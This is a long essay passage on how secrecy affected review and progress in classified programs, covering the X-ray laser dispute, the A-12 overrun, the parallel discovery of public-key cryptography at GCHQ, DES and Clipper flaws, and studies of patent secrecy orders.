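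The rivalry had also weakened. Tabirian (2016), in *Committee*, reported that design competition was no longer adequate to maintain the skills needed to design and produce weapons. This also matters for review, because someone who has never designed a weapon will probably find it harder to spot flaws in someone else's design.

### JASON and other cleared outsiders

A cleared outside reviewer is an expert who is allowed to see a program's secrets but does not work for it. The best-known American group of such reviewers is JASON, which began in 1960 and consists mostly of university scientists. They meet each summer and study technical questions for the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other agencies. Because they earn their living elsewhere and choose JASON's new members themselves, they can be blunter than a laboratory's employees.

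JASON's members still depend on the agencies in other ways. A sponsor usually chooses the question and arranges the briefings, much as an AI developer decides what an outside evaluator of its models may see. The group has no authority to stop a program, and sponsors can stop paying for its advice, as the Pentagon's research agency did in 2002 in a dispute over who could choose new members. The Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON in 2019, and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories kept the group going.

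The arrangement worked well in JASON's review of plutonium aging. In 2006 JASON examined studies by Livermore and Los Alamos of how long the plutonium cores of American weapons would last. It agreed that most types of core would last at least a century, much longer than earlier planning had assumed, and it published an unclassified summary. The laboratories wanted the review, the question was narrow, and the reviewers could see the data. In 2019 JASON returned to the subject and urged the government to resume a focused research program on aging, but it could only recommend this.

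### The 1970 task force on secrecy

Late in 1969 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technical matters, set up a task force to study classification. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had just finished a term as president of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired it. The other members were Alexander Flax, William McMillan, William McLean, Marshall Rosenbluth, Jack Ruina, Robert Sproull, Gerald Tape and Teller. Most had run or advised secret programs, so they were not predisposed to oppose secrecy. They consulted Pentagon research and security officials, the director of Livermore, Admiral Hyman Rickover of the nuclear navy, and the physicists Luis Alvarez and Eugene Wigner, among others.

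The task force reported to the Defense Science Board (1970) that the classification system needed "major surgery". It thought the government could usefully reduce the amount of classified scientific and technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent". It wanted most research and early development to be open, with secrecy concentrated on the stage close to production, when engineers have detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques to protect. It also guessed that tightly held information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital.

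The 90 percent figure covers both classifying less and classifying it for a shorter time, so the task force was not claiming that nine out of ten secrets had never deserved protection. The amount of secret material at any moment is roughly the amount classified each year multiplied by the number of years it stays secret. At the time, much Top Secret technical information took twelve years to become fully open. If all technical information followed that schedule, a five-year limit would reduce the total by 58 percent even if officials kept classifying as much as before. To reach 90 percent, they would also have to classify 76 percent less each year. A one-year limit alone would reduce the total by 92 percent.

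The figure is a judgment by nine experienced people, several of whom had seen a great many secrets. As far as their report shows, they did not take a sample of documents and count how many could safely be released. They said that they lacked the time and staff to explore everything, and they examined how classification worked in detail in only a few cases. They did not consider the financial cost of security measures. Their experience makes the figure worth taking seriously, but it could easily be wrong by a large amount.

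The historical evidence has a similar weakness. The task force credited the 1946 release of wartime research with greatly increasing the American lead in microwave electronics and computers, and said that work on civilian nuclear reactors accelerated after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. Both claims are plausible, but industry also had strong commercial reasons to invest in these fields, and the government probably found it easiest to release research that had civilian uses. Without a similar field that stayed secret to compare, it is difficult to say how much of the progress came from openness.

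The task force's members thought that special access programs were "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs". They argued that during the Second World War even a restricted program could draw on varied talents, because most of the best American scientists worked full time on secret projects. By 1970 many of the best worked on defense only occasionally, if at all, so a short access list was likely to leave out someone useful. The members examined Eighth Card, a special access program on high-energy lasers, and concluded that special access should never have applied to it. They did not explain what had gone wrong, and one case can't show how often special access does harm.

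The task force also warned that secrecy was making it hard for laboratories to recruit the most brilliant people. Some members were drawn to complete openness, but the task force did not recommend it. It accepted, for example, that the weaknesses of weapons already in service could stay secret, but added that the restrictions must not keep anyone from recognizing or fixing a weakness.

### The X-ray laser

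Teller had put his name to a report warning that classification could stifle "critical discussion and review". In the 1980s he backed a classified project that had this problem, Livermore's effort to develop an X-ray laser. The laser would use a nuclear explosion to produce intense beams of X-rays in the instant before the blast destroyed the device. Its supporters hoped the beams could destroy missiles in flight. The work became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's program to develop a defense against Soviet missiles.

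On December 22, 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser. He said that three factors measured in a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the program was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the national security adviser Robert McFarlane about a much brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if that force came into its field of view. Super-Excalibur was then mostly theory and had not been tested in a nuclear explosion. In April 1985 Lowell Wood, another Livermore physicist, briefed CIA director William Casey on a weapon with many beams that could aim at separate targets.

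Roy Woodruff, the associate director at Livermore responsible for the program, called these statements "overly optimistic and technically incorrect". He thought that much of the physics was still unknown and that nobody could yet tell whether the laser would work as a weapon, though he didn't deny that it worked in some form.

#### The doubtful measurements

Even the laser's brightness was hard to measure. The scientists had to measure the beam's total power, its color, how much it spread and how long it lasted, all next to a nuclear explosion. The instrument that measured total power had to survive long enough to record a pulse so intense that it affected the instrument. The suspect parts were reportedly beryllium mirrors that could give off X-rays of their own and make the laser look brighter than it was.

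On November 12, 1985, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore and in JASON had found serious technical problems in the laser program. The earliest critical review it described dated from August 1984. Two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Bill Green, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to investigate. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) rejected the newspaper's description of a "design flaw" in the instrument but confirmed that past tests had given inaccurate figures for the laser's power. Livermore's own scientists had raised questions when they analyzed the data. GAO said it could not explain in an unclassified report why it thought there was no design flaw, so outsiders could not judge whether the distinction mattered.

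GAO interviewed the critics named in the newspaper and found that all of them were program participants or peer reviewers, and that they generally supported the research. Once Livermore accepted that there was a problem, it acted fairly quickly. Its officials gave the Strategic Defense Initiative's managers one set of results in June 1985 and a corrected set in July, and the experimenters rearranged some of their instruments.

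This was a success for secret peer review, because people with clearances discovered the error in a very difficult measurement without any help from the public. But if the newspaper's date is right, the correction came nearly a year after the first critical review, though that review may not have raised the same problem. In the meantime, Wood had briefed Casey using the uncorrected results.

#### Woodruff's unsent letters

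Woodruff had a harder time correcting what Teller had told officials. Days after the 1983 letter, he drafted a reply to Keyworth that would have replaced "essentially quantitative agreement" with "solid qualitative agreement" and said that the laser was not ready for engineering. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send it, so Woodruff didn't. Batzel later explained that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

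In January 1985 Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze. He wrote that with the program's existing budget, even the original and much dimmer design, Excalibur, could not reach its brightness goal in that century. He thought it might do so in the foreseeable future with about $150 million a year, but a complete weapon would take more years and several billion dollars. He called the device that could shoot down the whole Soviet land-based force "not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, this time because it discussed funding outside the normal budget process, and suggested that he make his case in person.

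Woodruff met Keyworth briefly in February 1984. A year later he spent about two hours with Nitze, going through Teller's letter in detail, but left him nothing in writing. He could not get a meeting with Casey, and he never raised the subject with McFarlane because he assumed Batzel would also object to a letter to McFarlane. He resigned as associate director in October 1985 and in 1987 filed a grievance against the laboratory, alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him.

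GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) found that the laboratory's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he objected to, which complicates the picture of him as a lone honest critic. In a January 1984 memorandum, he had described two of Teller's three factors as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which is if anything stronger than Teller's phrase. In February 1985 he circulated a draft letter inside Livermore that said it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". The later version that the Energy Department received left out that statement but did warn that the physics might prove difficult.

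However, GAO took the official statements as its standard and compared Teller's and Wood's with them. It did not set out to decide whether Teller was right, and it checked neither set of statements against the physics. If everyone at Livermore was too optimistic, the statements would agree and this method would miss the problem. Livermore scientists with knowledge of the program also disagreed about how accurate the disputed statements were. Representative Pete Stark later asked GAO to retract the report, but according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, the agency stood by it.

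The Energy Department had meanwhile asked George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to look into Woodruff's allegations. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as their own. The officials who received the claims told Foster they did not feel misled. Dacey thought Batzel had been within his rights, although he conceded the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had put more of his views in writing. Both investigators were distinguished and well informed, but they had spent much of their careers in the same small community.

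#### Why the criticism did so little

The reviewers could show that a measurement was wrong, but not that a desk-sized weapon would never work, because it was still only an idea. In February 1986 Batzel told a House committee that no data supported the claim that such a weapon could work, and he later told GAO that none refuted it. Most of the Livermore scientists who gave GAO an opinion about achieving Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years thought it conceivable, or at least not impossible. An official who heard both sides could easily conclude that the experts differed only in temperament.

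Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle in public. In an open field, Woodruff could have published a reply and invited other physicists to check the numbers, but his director controlled the laboratory's written correspondence, and nobody without a clearance could see the test results. Congress began asking detailed questions only after part of the dispute had leaked to a newspaper.

Teller would have been influential even without secrecy. He was famous and had easy access to the White House, and Reagan's officials wanted missile defense to work. Scientists in unclassified fields also oversell their ideas to politicians. Livermore's leaders had reason to keep officials interested because they were asking for more money. I suspect these pressures explain why officials heard the optimistic claims, while secrecy helps explain why outside scientists found those claims so hard to challenge.

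In 1987 an American Physical Society panel of outside experts with access to classified information published a study of laser and particle-beam weapons. The study concluded that scientists would have to validate many physical concepts before they could evaluate the X-ray laser's use in missile defense. This conclusion was close to Woodruff's view, but the study appeared more than three years after Teller's first letter, and only after a government security review lasting several months. Livermore's work on the X-ray laser gradually ended by the early 1990s without producing a usable weapon.

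### Two secret aircraft

The X-ray laser's reviewers could see the evidence, but special access programs may entirely exclude the people whose job is to find problems. Two stealth aircraft, designed to be hard for radar to detect, were developed under such rules with very different results.

#### Have Blue and the F-117

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon's research agency asked companies to design an aircraft that radar could barely see. Lockheed gave the job to the Skunk Works, a small division known for building secret aircraft quickly. One of its mathematicians had found a method in a paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which the Soviet Union had published openly. The method let Lockheed calculate how a shape made of flat panels would reflect radar waves.

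In 1976 Lockheed and Northrop each put a model on a pole at a test range so that the government could compare their radar reflections. Lockheed won and built two small test aircraft under the name Have Blue, the first of which flew in December 1977. Both crashed, but the pilots survived. By then the program had shown that the low-reflection design worked. The Air Force ordered the larger F-117 in 1978. It first flew in June 1981, about a year later than planned, and entered service in 1983. The government did not acknowledge it until 1988.

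A small secret team had fewer visitors to brief and needed approval from fewer offices. The engineers, mechanics and test pilots worked close together, so they could tell the right person about a problem the same day. Competing officials had fewer chances to add their own requirements. These advantages resemble the focus that Groves claimed for compartmentalization, but most of them come from a small team and a short chain of command, which an unclassified project could also have.

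The engineers also tested their work frequently, so they did not have to rely on their own opinion. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, recalled a day when an aircraft suddenly became conspicuous on radar because three screws were not quite tight. The test range revealed this kind of mistake without an outside reviewer, but other mistakes got through. In April 1982, the first production F-117 crashed on takeoff and badly injured its pilot because somebody had crossed the connections in its flight controls.

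#### The A-12

The A-12 was to be the Navy's stealthy, carrier-based attack plane. In January 1988, the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a development contract with a ceiling of $4.777 billion. The companies were supposed to pay any costs above that. The A-12 was a special access program from the start.

The Pentagon already had some warning that such programs could escape scrutiny. *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System* reports that a 1985 commission under General Richard Stilwell found that decisions to classify were rarely examined closely. The commission recommended that the Defense Department review every special access program once to confirm that it should keep that status.

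Wayne Abba was the Defense Department's senior analyst for contract performance. His office normally collected cost data on large contracts and independently estimated their final cost. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026) recalls that officials denied the office routine oversight of the A-12 because the program was so highly classified. It got access only on March 26, 1990, more than two years after the contract began, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was reviewing major aircraft programs. Abba's supervisor, Gary Christle, compared the contractors' monthly reports with the records of earlier aircraft. Within a day or two, he concluded that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling and finish at least a year late.

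The speed of Christle's analysis is the strongest evidence that secrecy did harm here. He needed no new tests or informants, because the contractors had been sending the Navy the information every month. But he had arrived late. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, considered him very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and accepted the assurances of the Navy and the contractors instead. On April 26 Cheney told Congress that the program was in good shape. On May 31 the Navy ordered six more aircraft for about $1.2 billion, and the next day the contractors admitted that they would miss the schedule and exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

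Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led an inquiry into how this had happened. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) accepted and summarized his findings. Beach found that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the problems, but people had not operated them properly. The program manager had underestimated the importance of bad cost data, and his superiors had failed to supervise the contract or pass on what they knew. Abba adds that the inquiry found that both companies had excellent cost control systems and that analysts had read the trends correctly, but that no manager had relied on their reports. Abba is hardly neutral, since he admired and worked for Christle, who served on Beach's team and drafted its recommendations on cost control.

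Secrecy was only part of the explanation, because several people with access gave warnings that their superiors set aside. A Navy cost analyst told the program manager in 1989 that costs might exceed the ceiling by as much as $200 million. That October the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million excess and a one-year delay, but withdrew the document after Betti and the Secretary of the Navy disagreed. In May 1990, after the contractors had privately admitted the problem, an admiral kept the program manager from telling the Navy's acquisition chief. Giving Christle access two years earlier might have strengthened the dissenters, but he would still have needed someone willing to act on what he said.

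In January 1990, a team of Pentagon cost analysts visited General Dynamics. Security regulations required them to leave their notes with the company so that it could check them for secrets and send them on. The company lost one set, then concluded that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over the work of the people overseeing it.

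Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes, along with protective Navy officials, timid Pentagon staff and overoptimistic contractors. Officials kept Cheney's staff away, abandoned standard reports and passed on information by word of mouth. But the companies also lacked experience with the advanced composite materials the plane required, and it was about 8,000 pounds overweight. The companies had allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal. They were reluctant to share technology because they were competing against each other for a fighter contract. Their fixed-price contract gave them another reason to hide bad news, since admitting an overrun would reduce their progress payments.

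Cheney refused to rescue the program, and the Navy canceled the contract on January 7, 1991. GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991) reports that the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on it by then, and that the contractors expected the work to cost $5.4 billion while the Navy expected $7.5 billion. Christle's estimate of at least $5.8 billion, which took him a couple of days to produce, was between the two.

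#### What the comparison can show

The F-117 and A-12 were both special access programs, so secrecy alone can't explain why the F-117 succeeded and the A-12 failed. The F-117 had a single main contractor that had already tested the riskiest idea on two small aircraft. The A-12 went to two companies that distrusted each other and had to develop and manufacture a difficult new design at the same time. The C-17 transport, which Cheney examined in the same review, also had a fixed-price contract and ran far over its ceiling, even though McDonnell Douglas was building it without comparable secrecy.

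Secrecy probably did more harm to the A-12 than to the F-117 because the A-12's managers most needed someone to contradict them. At the Skunk Works, engineers could learn from a radar test within hours that they were wrong. The A-12's cost reports could also have revealed trouble early, but managers could dispute or ignore them, and the independent analysts who might have made that harder did not have access. Outside review of the F-117 was also limited, and the program's success doesn't prove that its overseers would have caught a serious cost overrun.

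The A-12's contractors also claimed later that the government had learned a great deal about building stealth aircraft from the F-117 and the B-2 bomber, but had failed to share what they needed. If so, compartmentalization between stealth programs contributed to the A-12's failure. But the contractors were defending themselves against a demand for more than a billion dollars, and judging their claim required examining some of the government's most sensitive secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the courts could not examine those secrets, so no judge ever decided whether the claim was true.

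## Building on secret discoveries: cryptology and withheld patents

Historians who want to judge how much secrecy harmed a program usually have to guess what its scientists would have done without it. Cryptology, the study of making and breaking codes, requires less guessing. Secret and open researchers have several times solved the same problem independently, and governments have since released enough papers for outsiders to compare the dates. Patents that the US government withheld for a few years allow a rougher comparison across thousands of inventions.

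Secrecy can harm research in three ways that people often confuse: researchers repeat each other's work, discoveries go unused, and errors go unfound. Evidence that work was repeated does not show that errors survived, and most of the available evidence concerns only one of these harms.

### Encrypting without a shared secret

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need the same secret key before they could start, so armed forces in the 1960s had to manage vast quantities of key material. Public-key encryption avoids the need for a shared secret by giving the recipient two keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key will decrypt it, and nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time.

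James Ellis thought of encryption without a shared secret key while at CESG, the part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ (Bletchley Park's successor) that protected government communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that everyone, himself included, had considered it obviously impossible. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report that proposed an odd way to keep telephone calls private. The recipient adds noise to the line while the sender talks, and subtracts it afterward because he knows what he added. An eavesdropper hears speech obscured by noise. The system was impractical, but it needed no shared key, because the recipient took part in the encryption.

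Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within a few minutes proved that it could in principle. He imagined ciphers as enormous look-up tables that everyone, including the enemy, may own. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in one table to get x, and sends x. The sender looks up x together with the message in a second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z together with k in a third table, which is designed to return the message. Anyone without k would have to search the tables backward, which is hopeless if they are large and random enough. Nobody could build such tables, so someone still had to find a calculation that behaved like them.

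Ellis wrote up the proof in January 1970 but left others to find a suitable calculation, because his number theory was weak. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and announces only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Reversing the calculation requires P and Q, and finding them from N is extremely hard if the primes are hundreds of digits long.

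For example, suppose the primes are 5 and 7, so N is 35, and the message is 3. Dividing 3³⁵ by 35 leaves a remainder of 12, so the sender transmits 12. The recipient divides 12⁵ by 7 and 12³ by 5, and gets a remainder of 3 both times. The only number below 35 that leaves both remainders is 3, so that is the message. The recipient worked out the exponents from the primes. The first is 5 because 5 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 − 1, and the second is 3 because 7 × 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 − 1.

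Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, later devised a way for two people to create a shared secret key by communicating in public. Both know a number x and a large number q. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when xᵃ is divided by q. The other picks a secret number b and does the same with xᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and again takes the remainder after dividing by q. Both get the same key, the remainder of xᵃᵇ, and an eavesdropper who saw only the two transmissions can't practically calculate it.

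### Three leads over the open researchers

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, made the same discoveries without knowing about GCHQ's work. Ellis's reference list gives the dates.

| Idea | Secret paper at GCHQ | Open paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption needs no shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | over 6 years |
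| Encryption with the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | over 3 years |
| Creating a shared key in public | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap should be longer, since Ellis says that Williamson wrote his idea down long after he had it. The two prime-number methods also differ slightly. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman let the recipient choose the encryption exponent, while Cocks always used N. Ellis considered the differences superficial, though he granted that being able to choose the exponent can simplify encryption.

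GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a usable method. Open researchers found one less than a year after Diffie and Hellman's June 1976 paper. Publication very likely helped, because it brought the problem to people who knew the number theory that Ellis lacked, whereas GCHQ had to wait until such a person joined its staff. But this compares only one secret effort with one open effort, and the two had different starting points, since Diffie and Hellman had been thinking about the problem before they published. Nobody knows how long Ellis would have needed if he had worked alongside a number theorist.

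According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman introduced digital signatures along with public-key cryptography. Ellis's history does not claim signatures for GCHQ. Signatures reverse the usual order of the keys, since the owner applies the private key to a document and anyone can check the result with the public key. Businesses that deal with strangers need this more than armies do, which may be why people outside an intelligence agency thought of it. At least one scheme from the open researchers turned out to be weak. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published it in 1977, basing it on a different mathematical problem, which nobody at GCHQ had anticipated.

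#### What each group did with it

The open discovery became the basis of most of the security protocols in regular use on the Internet. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that GCHQ released nothing until December 1997, when it put online the first of six papers from 1970 to 1987. The same article says Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. Ellis had died a few days before the release (Schneier, 1998, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*).

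It is harder to say whether GCHQ left its discovery unused. Ellis declined to mention any specific applications, so his history can't settle the question. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, a newsletter article, repeats a report that GCHQ hesitated because it was unsure the method was foolproof. This is weak evidence, but the hesitation would have been sensible. Cocks's method is safe only if nobody has a fast way to find the two primes, and a small secret group's failure to find such a way is little reason to think none exists. After 1977 mathematicians all over the world could try, and their failure gave users stronger grounds for trusting the method than GCHQ could have provided by itself.

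GCHQ's 24 years of secrecy delayed the public's access to encryption by at most the three years and four months between Cocks's discovery and the MIT group's. That delay probably did little harm, since few people had computers to connect in 1973. A handful of academics spent some of their time repeating the work. The delay was short partly by luck, because nobody at GCHQ could have known in 1973 that someone else would soon find the answer. According to the textbook passage published by O'Reilly, the secret environment worked against the inventors. That is true of their fame and careers, but it is not clear that secrecy made Britain's codes any worse.

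Ellis defended the system. He wrote that most scientists want to be the first to publish, but cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it, so cryptographers work in closed communities large enough to maintain quality. The history of codebreaking partly supports him.

### Secret researchers ahead: DES and SHA

An IBM team developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. The cipher scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using small substitution tables called S-boxes. The designers did not explain how they had chosen the tables, so outsiders suspected them of hiding a weakness there.

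In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general way to attack such ciphers. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to learn about the key. DES resisted the attack far better than it would have with random S-boxes. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Don Coppersmith of the IBM team then revealed that the team had known the method in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to defeat it.

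In 1994, Coppersmith gave a fuller account in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. With the team's safeguards, an attacker needs the victim to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes (about a million gigabytes) of messages chosen by the attacker. The suspicious tables had therefore made DES stronger. An encyclopedia article on DES hosted by SolarSPELL cites the journalist Steven Levy's account that the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, asked IBM to keep the attack method secret. Coppersmith said it was kept secret because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it could harm national security. The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* gives the related reason that disclosure would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

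Biham and Shamir thus repeated work that was sixteen years old. The secrecy also left flaws in other people's ciphers. Biham and Shamir's book applies the method to FEAL, Khafre, LOKI, REDOC-II and several other designs. The inventors of these ciphers could have tested them against the attack if they had known about it. People who relied on the ciphers were exposed to anyone who did know about the attack. For the American government, this was the benefit of the secret, at least as long as the people using weak ciphers were foreigners.

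In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which breaks DES with fewer messages than differential cryptanalysis. The S-boxes offer no special protection against it, so the IBM team and the NSA, despite their lead in other areas, had probably missed it.

The NSA was also ahead of open researchers on the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which it designed and the government published as a standard in 1993. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and it has failed if someone can produce two files with the same fingerprint. Within about a year the NSA said it had found a flaw, but it did not say what the flaw was. The corrected standard of 1995 added a single small step to the calculation. In 1998 the French researchers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked on the original version but not the corrected one.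 The NSA had released a flawed design, but it found the mistake some four years before anyone else published it. Open researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang found an attack on the corrected version in 2005.

Outsiders usually learn that secret researchers were ahead only after catching up with them. Coppersmith spoke publicly after Biham and Shamir had published, and GCHQ did so after its idea had spread across the Internet. Discoveries that nobody outside has matched are still secret, so they are missing from the comparison. When Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since, Coppersmith chose not to answer. The known cases therefore probably understate how far ahead secret researchers were and overstate how common duplicated effort is. However, agencies have little reason to publicize their failures, which biases the record the other way.

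### Finding the flaws in secret designs: Clipper and SOLILOQUY

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in with a warrant. It used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the escrow field, which contained the call's key in a form officials could unlock. To stop people from omitting the field or sending invalid data in its place, the receiving chip checked a 16-bit checksum and would not work if the checksum was wrong.

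Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that this check was too short. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so someone who wanted to keep the police out could generate random escrow fields until one passed. This would take about 65,000 attempts on average, which a computer could make in under an hour. The call would then have Skipjack's full protection, and the police would have no usable key. Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a prototype of a related device and thinking about what a dishonest user would do, without breaking Skipjack or even seeing it.

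The government had already let five outside cryptographers examine the Skipjack cipher in 1993, and they reported no significant weakness. But their report dealt with the cipher, while the flaw was in the part of the system that was supposed to guarantee police access. Like JASON's studies, the review was limited by the question it covered. This is the clearest evidence in cryptology that an error survived inside a secret design until someone outside could test it. However, the NSA may have known that the checksum was short and accepted it because the field had little room. In that case, the short checksum was a compromise that secrecy hid from the people debating the policy.

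GCHQ did better with SOLILOQUY, a key-agreement method whose security depended on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. According to The Register (2014), CESG first proposed it in 2007, with a public key of between 3,000 and 10,000 bits. Between 2010 and 2013, Peter Campbell, Michael Groves and Dan Shepherd of CESG developed "a reasonably efficient quantum attack" on it, one that would run on a quantum computer. They cancelled the project and published their reasons.

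Working in secret, CESG found a serious flaw in its own design and acted on it before anyone had to rely on the method. This took between three and six years, and it is impossible to say whether open researchers would have been quicker. Meanwhile, the secrecy let a few open researchers repeat the error by building encryption schemes on much the same lattice problem. CESG did not publish its doubts until 2014, the year the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein publicly suggested a similar line of attack.

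### Patents under wartime secrecy orders

Cryptology offers vivid cases, but too few to estimate the average effect of secrecy. Patents provide the best evidence for that. Inventors normally disclose to the public how an invention works in exchange for a temporary monopoly. In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defense. An inventor who received an order could not discuss the invention or appeal the order, and faced up to two years in prison for disobeying.

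Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the effects of these orders. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 of them during the war, covering roughly one application in 25, and in November 1945 it canceled nearly all that were still in force. Gross found 8,475 of the applications in the archives of three agencies, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after 1945. To measure follow-on work, meaning inventions that build on an earlier result, he counted later patents that cited the secret ones.

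Officials picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would mislead. The secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross instead made use of the program's sudden end, which meant that an inventor who filed in 1940 might have to keep quiet for five years, but one who filed in 1945 for only months. If secrecy itself does harm, secret patents filed earlier in the war should do worse, relative to other patents of the same class and year, than those filed later. As a further check, he looked at some 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

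Across the whole sample, he found no detectable effect on whether later patents ever cited a secret one. An effect appears only when he separates firms by whether they had contracts with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that Vannevar Bush directed. Among firms without contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any citation than comparable patents that officials had reviewed and left open, a loss that contractors' patents don't show. For noncontractors' patents filed in 1945, the difference was 12.9 points more favorable to the secret ones than in 1940, though the estimates rise unevenly in the years between. About 86 percent of these patents were eventually cited, so the change is about 15 percent of the average citation rate.

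Most of the missing citations would have come three or four years after the invention. Gross calls this gap a lost generation of follow-on work. Later inventors cited the long-secret patents about as often as the others, so the ideas were not permanently forgotten. He also found evidence in commercial products that discoveries went unused for a time. He searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a given catalog, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

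Secrecy orders also seem to have discouraged some inventors from patenting in the affected fields. Gross estimates that a firm without research contracts was about 40 percentage points less likely to patent anything in a field between 1946 and 1950 if all its wartime applications in that field had been made secret than if almost none had. Small firms reacted more strongly than large ones. The drop reflects the loss of patent rights and customers as well as the ban on disclosure, whereas most classified research has a government customer from the start. Gross could not be sure whether these firms invented less or only stopped filing.

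There is good evidence that the orders kept the inventions out of public view. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that they became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This evidence can't show whether spies learned of the inventions, because spies don't publish what they find.

Citations are an imperfect measure for this period. The Patent Office began printing them only in February 1947, so Gross could not see most of the follow-on work from the war itself. Patent examiners also supplied nearly all of them, so a citation shows that two inventions are related but does not show that one inventor learned from another. Gross therefore also tracked the new title words, which he could follow through the war years, and got similar results from a much smaller sample.

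### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made secrecy orders a permanent policy, with annual renewals and a right of appeal. The orders are now rare. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171, about one for every 5,000 of the 5.8 million applications.

*Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines what happens while a secrecy order is in force. Nobody can cite the secret patent during that time because nobody can see it, so the study tracks citations to the older patents on which the secret invention built. Inventions inspired by a published one often cite the same older patents it did, so hiding an invention should reduce citations to the patents it built on.

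They started with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. They matched each older patent that a secret patent had cited with older patents that ordinary patents had cited. The matches had to come from the same year and technical class and have exactly the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order. After excluding foreign-owned patents and secrecy orders that lasted three years or less, they had 505 patents cited by secret patents and 1,244 comparison patents.

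The ancestors of secret patents received 1.35 fewer citations while the orders were in force. The researchers report this as a drop of about 40 percent, measured against the average of 3.31 for both groups together. The raw averages, 2.33 against 3.72, give a drop of 37 percent, and a statistical model better suited to counts gives 29 percent, so about a third is a fair summary. The gap had not closed five years after the orders ended.

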